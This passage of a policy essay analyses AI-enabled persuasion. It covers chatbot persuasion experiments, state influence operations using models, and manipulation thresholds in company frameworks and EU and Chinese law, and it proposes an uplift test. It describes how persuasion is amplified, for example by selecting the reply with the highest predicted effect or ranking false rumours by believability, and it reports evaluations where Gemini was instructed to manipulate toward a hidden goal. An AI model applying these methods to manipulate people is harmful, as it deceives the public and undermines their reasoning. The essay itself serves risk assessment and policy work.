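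The Malaysian case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that spread political messages through sham journalists and a think tank. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) adds that Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

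These cases mainly show models helping with profiling, planning, writing and managing accounts. Profiling a constituency is a step towards predicting its reactions, but an operator who knows that a district is religious still doesn't know which of ten religious messages will work there. Apparently, no 2026 operation is publicly known to have relied on a model to forecast how people would react to particular messages. This is weak evidence that none did, because a developer can find records of someone asking its commercial chatbot to play the target voters, but can't see what someone does with an open model on their own computers.

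DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. To support the argument, a forecasting tool would have to increase that effect, not just the number of posts.

### Persuading people without predicting them

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion suggest that a persuader may not need to predict much about the audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

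The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the argument to the person. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and trained a separate model to pick replies using facts such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

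This seriously challenges the idea that detailed profiles are the main danger. But the same study also tested prediction directly and found that it helped. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open Llama models and made the smaller one about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already refined, the gain was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter much.

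Predicting which reply works on people in general helped open models about five times as much as knowing who the person was. Training those models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. A manipulator may therefore gain more from a good forecast of the average reaction than from millions of personal profiles. The weakness of digital twins is consistent with this.

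A conversation also requires less prediction than an advertisement, because the chatbot can answer people's objections as they raise them, while the writer of an advertisement has to anticipate them. Forecasting should therefore matter more for advertisements and posts, though Hackenburg and colleagues found these less persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

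As in El and Zou's experiment, trying to make the messages more persuasive made them less accurate. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to concentrate on facts lowered accuracy more. With it, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods again seem to be a by-product of producing many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

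Newer experiments confirm that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. But when the researchers limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The model's advantage seems to have come from saying more, not from understanding the person better.

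### How much of the effect survives

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The models had also persuaded people to give more money to Save the Children than canvassers had, but after four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision to donate.

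So the premise that the effect lasts is partly true. Two points of movement after many months is remarkable for one short conversation, but a persuader who relies on it would have to persuade people repeatedly. These figures also come from conversations, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a post that someone reads for three seconds.

### Bad simulations, rivals and scarce attention

Simulated audiences may mislead manipulators who rely on them. Synthetic voters have exaggerated the effects of messages, underestimated swings and reacted too uniformly to news. Claudio Novelli writes in Tech Policy Press that language models imitate average behaviour well but outliers badly, and that outliers are often the people who change other people's opinions. A propagandist could therefore choose a message that pleases ordinary simulated people and fail to foresee that an activist would turn the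 public against it.

This protects the public only partly, because bad simulations can mislead honest politicians too. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, worries in the same article that leaders will take their idea of the public from AI and repeat it to the real public as fact, which could happen without either side intending to deceive.

Competition may also cancel the gains. If two parties each use a model to make their advertisements one point more effective, neither gets ahead. Cheap forecasts make this more likely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals.

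But if both parties train their messages on simulated voters and get the side effect that El and Zou observed, voters receive more falsehoods from each side, even though the effects on the election result cancel out. Voters may not notice. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling of having been lied to.

Many targets of manipulation, such as scam victims or a small charity facing a false rumour, also have no organised group to respond on their behalf. Ohlberg explains that firms in China can combine paid commenting with censorship of the other side, which they generally can't do abroad. Even when rivals have equal access to the best models, the companies that supply the models can influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

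The hardest obstacle is getting people's attention. Researchers in the 2026 experiments paid participants, who talked for a median of 14 minutes. Suppose that outside an experiment only one voter in 500 would finish such a conversation, and that each who did moved by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the electorate would then move by 0.026 points. Using a forecast to make the conversation 30% more persuasive would add 0.008 points, while getting a second voter in every 500 to finish it would add 0.026. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise argue that, for online content in general, the number of people who see it varies far more than the strength of its effect on each of them.

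### Cheap trials and good timing

People who take the risk seriously can reply that even weak forecasts would help a manipulator choose among many drafts. But anyone who publishes in bulk can promote whatever is already spreading, so a model helps most when real trials are expensive or risk exposing the operation. A small campaign can't afford experiments, and investigators are more likely to notice a covert operation if it posts a hundred failed drafts. Testing messages privately on simulated people would avoid that exposure, so the absence of visible trials doesn't prove that no testing is happening.

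Another reply, for which attention matters, is that a conversation's timing may matter more than its wording. If about 40% of a conversation's effect survives a month and a seventh survives ten months, a conversation on the eve of an election has two and a half times the effect of one a month earlier and about seven times that of one ten months earlier. Better wording rarely makes that much difference. The two survival rates come from different experiments, so these ratios are rough, but the drop is too steep for that to change the conclusion.

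Election dates are public, however, so forecasting would help only with unscheduled moments, such as the day a local grievance is about to become a national one. Models were poor at predicting such moments in *SocietyBench*'s library dispute, and a manipulator can usually do well enough by watching for a surge and responding within minutes. GoLaxy's monitoring would be useful for that even if its plan to simulate audiences never worked.

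On this evidence, forecasting skill adds to the risk mainly by making other tools somewhat more effective. It would most clearly help an actor who already has an audience, such as a government, a party or an owner of popular accounts, and who would otherwise choose messages by guesswork. Even a large improvement in forecasting would do little for an actor with no audience.

### Anticipating panic, rumours and backlash

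The same predictions can help people who want to prevent harm. A health agency could try out several versions of a warning about contaminated water and drop any that seem likely to cause panic buying. Fact-checkers could prioritise the rumours likely to spread furthest, and a ministry could find out before announcing a policy that it will sound insulting. These users already have official channels and can openly test their messages on real people, so they face fewer obstacles than a covert manipulator.

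A warning system can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 rumours will spread widely, and a model flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 flagged rumours, or 7%, will spread widely. But fact-checkers who read those 107 will find 8 of the 10 that matter by reading about a tenth of the total. If a platform automatically deleted everything the model flagged, it would remove 99 rumours that would not have spread widely, some of them probably true.

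China has a large market for early warnings. According to Ohlberg, a central directive in 2016 made government bodies at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents". Hospitals, courts, universities and tax offices now routinely buy monitoring services, including systems that are supposed to flag criticism before it escalates. This demand doesn't show that the warnings are accurate.

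It also shows how easily defence can turn into suppression. In 2009 GoLaxy advertised its monitoring system with the example of the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder made many infants ill. An early warning of public anger could have led officials to recall the milk sooner or to silence the parents, and the forecast would have been equally accurate either way.

Defenders, like persuaders, can't learn the effect of their actions from a forecast alone. A health agency may know that a rumour will spread without knowing whether a public correction would stop it or introduce it to more people. To find out, the agency could take rumours that the model rates as equally likely to spread, correct a randomly chosen half of them early, and compare how many people come to believe the corrected and uncorrected rumours. It would have to exclude any rumour too dangerous to leave uncorrected.

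## Manipulation thresholds in company frameworks and law

The same forecast can help a health agency avoid a panic or help a propagandist start one, so developers and governments can't simply ban forecasting. Some have instead tried to decide how good a model must be at manipulation before it needs extra safeguards.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is based on a pathway to severe harm, such as a small group making a biological weapon. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm, then tests for them. If a model has them, the company must apply safeguards before release. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor users, verify their identities, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft.

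A good test measures uplift, meaning what the model adds to what someone could do without it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a laboratory trial that compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. If both groups fail at the same step, the models have not made that step easier, even if the models score well on biology exams.

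Because models improve between tests, Google DeepMind also sets a lower "alert threshold" that prompts a closer look. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. It stayed below the main threshold because it solved none of 13 more realistic challenges.

Manipulation is harder to fit into this scheme, because honest arguments also change people's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts and reasons to weigh. By this definition, predicting which of two honest leaflets will work better is not manipulation, but predicting which fear will stop people from checking a false claim is a step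 towards it.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation causes process harm, even when it fails, by undermining people's ability to decide for themselves. If it succeeds and people act against their own interests, it also causes outcome harm. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns outcome harm.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI set early thresholds for persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The framework listed persuasion among the risks OpenAI would track by testing its models before and after adding safeguards. Each risk had four levels, from "low" to "critical". A model reached "medium" on persuasion if its writing was about as persuasive as a typical news article, and "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

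OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 "medium" on persuasion, so the category did not stop either release. The levels were also so far apart that a model could become much more persuasive than a news article and still be far from able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

In a progress report for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated. Two months later, the company removed it in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Persuasion isn't on the framework's separate list of risks for further research either. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its guidelines for how models should behave, restrictions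 on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its new criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

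Persuasion is measurable, as the experiments in "From forecasting to manipulation" show, but it less clearly meets the severity criterion. An election won with false messages could seriously damage a democracy and still fail the test, because it may kill nobody and have no clear monetary cost. Voters can usually change their minds at the next election, but the winner might not hold one, so it is also debatable whether the damage is irreversible.

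In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI. But he argues that OpenAI should still track the risk, and points to how extreme the old "critical" level was. He has a point, because OpenAI can track a risk while leaving part of the response to others. If it had thought persuasion too slow-moving or too poorly understood for a firm commitment, it could have moved the risk to the research list.

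Fortune (2025) also reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism wasn't about persuasion, but it bears on forecasting. The chatbot experiments in "From forecasting to manipulation" included a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind. Tests of the standard model alone might have missed that ability.

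OpenAI's alternative of restricting uses applies to weak models as well as strong ones. But the company can enforce the restrictions only on its own services, and it can't always recognise a forbidden use. A request to rank twenty slogans may look the same whether it comes from a bakery or from a campaign that doesn't mention politics.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, keeps the threshold but still labels it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen through people's interactions with the model, and it must be one that can reasonably be expected to result in additional harm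 on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The company recommends fairly strong protection against theft for models that reach this level, but not the strongest it has defined. It reasons that very costly security isn't justified because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than some other harms and society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers measured people's opinions before and after, then asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

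Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing minds. However, only a few hundred people talked to the chatbots, so the study could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points between the models.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. For example, if 20% of people who read the flashcards changed their minds, their odds of changing would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9, so about 47% of people who talked to the chatbot would change their minds.

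The company concluded that the model was below even the alert threshold, despite this seemingly large effect. It didn't say what odds ratio would have reached that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came. The figure is also the highest of several, and it is for the model compared with flashcards, not with a skilled human persuader.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the same approach in nine larger studies of Gemini 3 Pro. The studies covered public policy, investment and health, and had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, while another had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

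In the policy studies, the chatbot instructed to manipulate used a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbot. Both changed more beliefs and won more commitments to sign a petition than the cards did, but the more manipulative chatbot had no significant advantage over the other.

This makes it hard to choose what a threshold should measure. If developers count manipulative techniques, they may miss the models that are best at changing minds. If they measure changed minds, as Google DeepMind mainly does, a model that persuades people with good evidence gets the same score as one that frightens them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy".

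The results also varied by subject and country. In the health studies, the chatbot instructed not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed significant differences. The safety test of Gemini 3 Pro used only British participants, so it gives little assurance about the model's effects in India.

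Ethics limits how realistic such tests can be. The researchers couldn't cause participants real harm, so they invented supplements, investment funds and charities, put small bonuses at stake, and explained the deception afterwards. Helen King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held beliefs and plans to study audio, video and models that act on their own.

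None of these studies measures forecasting directly. Anticipating how someone will respond may make a chatbot more persuasive, so its persuasion score may reflect that skill. But it can also make up for poor foresight by reacting to what the person says.

### Other developers

xAI, which develops the Grok models, treats manipulation as one of three areas in which its models' abilities could enable harm, alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Its test is much narrower than Google DeepMind's. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the only measure is MakeMeSay, a game designed by OpenAI. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word.

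Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games when it had to trick a version of Grok 3 Mini into saying a particular word, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, since it did badly at a particularly simple task. The game requires some forecasting, because a player has to predict which remarks will draw out the word. But it involves only one opponent and no person's beliefs, so a model that does badly at it might still be good at judging which rumour a frightened public will believe.

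Other companies left persuasion out of their thresholds. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but considered the ability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

### European and Chinese rules

European law requires many developers to assess manipulation anyway. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

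According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The methods it names are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold because it doesn't require people to interact with the model.

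The code lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the model capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, and it lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive separately. The words around "forecasting" suggest that the entry was meant for models that plan their own actions far ahead, not ones that predict poll results. But the wording does not exclude forecasts of public reactions, so a company looking for ways its model could enable manipulation has good reason to consider them.

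Each signatory sets its own thresholds for acceptable levels of the listed risks and explains its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office. It has to publish only a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Two companies could therefore set very different limits for manipulation without the public knowing.

The code's standards for testing may matter more for forecasting than the list. Evaluators must get at least as much out of a model as a realistic misuser could, including by fine-tuning it and connecting it to other tools. If propagandists could plausibly use a model to try messages on a thousand simulated voters, testing only a plain chatbot would fall short of this standard.

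Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

China's requirements depend on the type of service rather than the model's ability. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The phrase comes from older internet regulation, which applied it to services such as forums, microblogs, chat groups and livestreaming, where people can express opinions publicly or be mobilised to act together.

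A mediocre model in a popular chat app can therefore trigger these duties, while a highly capable model that a company uses only internally does not. That makes sense if the main danger is a model's reach, since reaching a large audience was often the hardest obstacle for the manipulators in "From forecasting to manipulation". But the rules exist largely to help the state control public debate, and they would not cover a company like GoLaxy if it used a model privately to plan propaganda.

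The differences are clearest in a hypothetical case where a covert group asks a model to rank 1,000 false rumours by how many people will believe them, and the group's own staff then post the top ten.

| Rules | Does the model's skill at ranking count? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not by itself, because the levels described content that the model creates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, though the rules on use may forbid the request |
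| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Probably not, because the public never interacts with the model |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, as a possible source of manipulation risk |
| China, 2023 | No, because the duties depend on the service offered to the public |

### Whether forecasting should count

The case in the table is a good reason to give forecasting its own threshold. Safeguards that stop a model from writing harmful messages may not stop it from selecting them, as the vaccination example in "Predicting which message will change minds" illustrates.

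Forecasting is also easier to test ethically than manipulation, because a model can forecast the results of polls and trials that other people are running anyway, and nobody has to manipulate participants for the test. A separate threshold could also cover harm that involves no persuasion, such as a state using predictions about its citizens to decide whom to watch.

General forecasting skill would be a poor trigger for safeguards because it does not lead to severe harm on its own. AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on general questions (see "Models against prediction markets and human forecasters"), so a threshold based on those scores might already require safeguards, even though predicting an interest rate or a football match doesn't help anyone deceive the public. Skill at predicting attention would be a poor trigger too, since a manipulator can often just watch which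 posts are already spreading.

It is also unclear what the safeguards would be. Newspapers, charities and shops have good reasons to ask which of two headlines people will prefer, so a model that refused such requests would be useless to them. If it answered only requests that looked harmless, people planning to manipulate the public could easily disguise theirs.

Others would argue against any threshold because pollsters and advertisers already do this work. Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, and that world includes opinion polls, focus groups and randomised tests of advertisements. Under the assumptions in "Predicting which message will change minds", a model whose predictions correlate with true effects at 0.3 is as useful as about $100 of testing per draft. A regulator would have to explain why the model needs safeguards when the $100 test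 does not. Safeguards on the best commercial models would also achieve little if open models, which anyone can download, predict nearly as well.

This is a strong argument about today's models, but it leaves out that a model can be used more secretly and on a larger scale than a trial. A trial needs participants, who may complain, and usually a testing company, which can turn a client away. Someone running a model on a private computer needs neither. Testing 1,000 drafts at $100 each would cost $100,000, while a model could rank them for almost nothing. A developer should also set a threshold before a model reaches it, so the weakness of current models justifies a high threshold rather than none.

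The remaining option is to treat forecasting as one component of manipulation. Evaluators would ask whether someone with the model could find a harmful message, get it to people and change what they do. Forecasting skill would count to the extent that it made this easier. A model that was excellent at forecasting elections would not cross the threshold, but one that reliably picked the most believable falsehood might.

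Evaluators need to include a trained predictor of replies when they test open models. In the chatbot experiments in "From forecasting to manipulation", testing the models without one would have underestimated what a determined user could achieve.

A combined threshold can still leave a gap, because a company may test only conversations and assume it has covered everything. Google DeepMind could close the gap in its framework by extending its definition to messages that a model helps someone choose, even if the public never talks to the model. With that change, the component approach would fit the evidence better than either alternative, because it links forecasting to a way of causing harm and allows for models becoming much better than polls and trials.

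### A test of forecasting uplift

No developer seems to have published a test that isolates this component. A useful test would measure how much better people choose messages with a model than with their existing tools.

Researchers could prepare forty issues with twenty new drafts for each, so that no model has seen the drafts or their results. They would randomly assign teams different tools. Some teams would have only public polls and their own experience. Others would also have a small randomised trial of each draft, a model, or both. Every team would choose one draft per issue, and the researchers would show the chosen drafts to new participants and measure their effects. The figures below are invented.

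| Tools | Average effect of the chosen drafts |
|---|---|
| Polls and experience | 1.2 points |
| Polls, experience and small trials | 1.5 points |
| Polls, experience and a model | 1.7 points |
| All of these | 1.9 points |

In this example, the model's uplift is 0.5 points for a covert group that can't run trials and 0.4 for a campaign that already runs them. The test should include novices as well as professionals, because a model that lets novices choose as well as an experienced campaign team would make more people capable of such an operation.

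Such a test would be large but affordable. Suppose that, on each issue, 1,000 people see the draft chosen with each set of tools, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Averaged over forty issues, the difference between two sets of tools would then have a standard error of about 0.14 points, before allowing for differences between issues and teams. An uplift of 0.5 points would be clearly detectable, but the model's lead of 0.2 points over small trials might not be. Testing all four sets of tools would require 160,000 participants and cost $400,000 at $2.50 each.

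At least half the issues should come from news that nobody expected when the researchers planned the test. The teams would be on call and have perhaps 48 hours after an event to choose a message. Polls would not yet reflect the public's reaction, and the model could not have learned it in training.

The same rounds could test forecasts of shifts. Each team would predict how opinion will change over the next two weeks if people see no message, and how much each draft would alter that change. The researchers would measure the change without a message by surveying a comparison group on both dates, and measure the effect of each draft through random assignment. They would score the predicted shifts against a forecast of no change and against the average movement after similar past events.

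Effects should also last, so the researchers could question participants again after a month and check whether the drafts that teams chose were still the more effective ones. To test reach as well, they could publish harmless drafts from similar accounts at random times and see whether teams with a model pick those that spread further.

A test using only honest messages would measure how well a model predicts persuasion, but not manipulation. Some drafts could make false claims about an invented town or product, followed by a full correction. The results might not carry over to real politics, where people have loyalties, but they would show whether the model is better at spotting believable falsehoods than convincing facts.

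Deciding what score should trigger safeguards is a matter of judgement. One can make a score more concrete by converting it into the size of the trial that would do equally well, as in "Predicting which message will change minds". On the same assumptions, a model whose predictions correlate with true effects at 0.6 does as well as a trial of 225 people per draft. Testing twenty drafts that way would take 4,500 people and cost $11,250. A government would hardly notice the saving, but a small group might value not having to show its drafts to 4,500 potential witnesses.

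A developer might set its alert threshold where novices using the model match professionals who run small trials, and its main threshold where they match professionals who run large trials, even after unexpected events. If a model crossed the main threshold, the developer could watch for accounts that rank many false political claims and check the identity of anyone who simulates audiences on a large scale. The model could still answer ordinary questions about headlines. The researchers should give the best open model the same test, because if it scores as high, these safeguards would mainly inconvenience people who weren't trying to hide.
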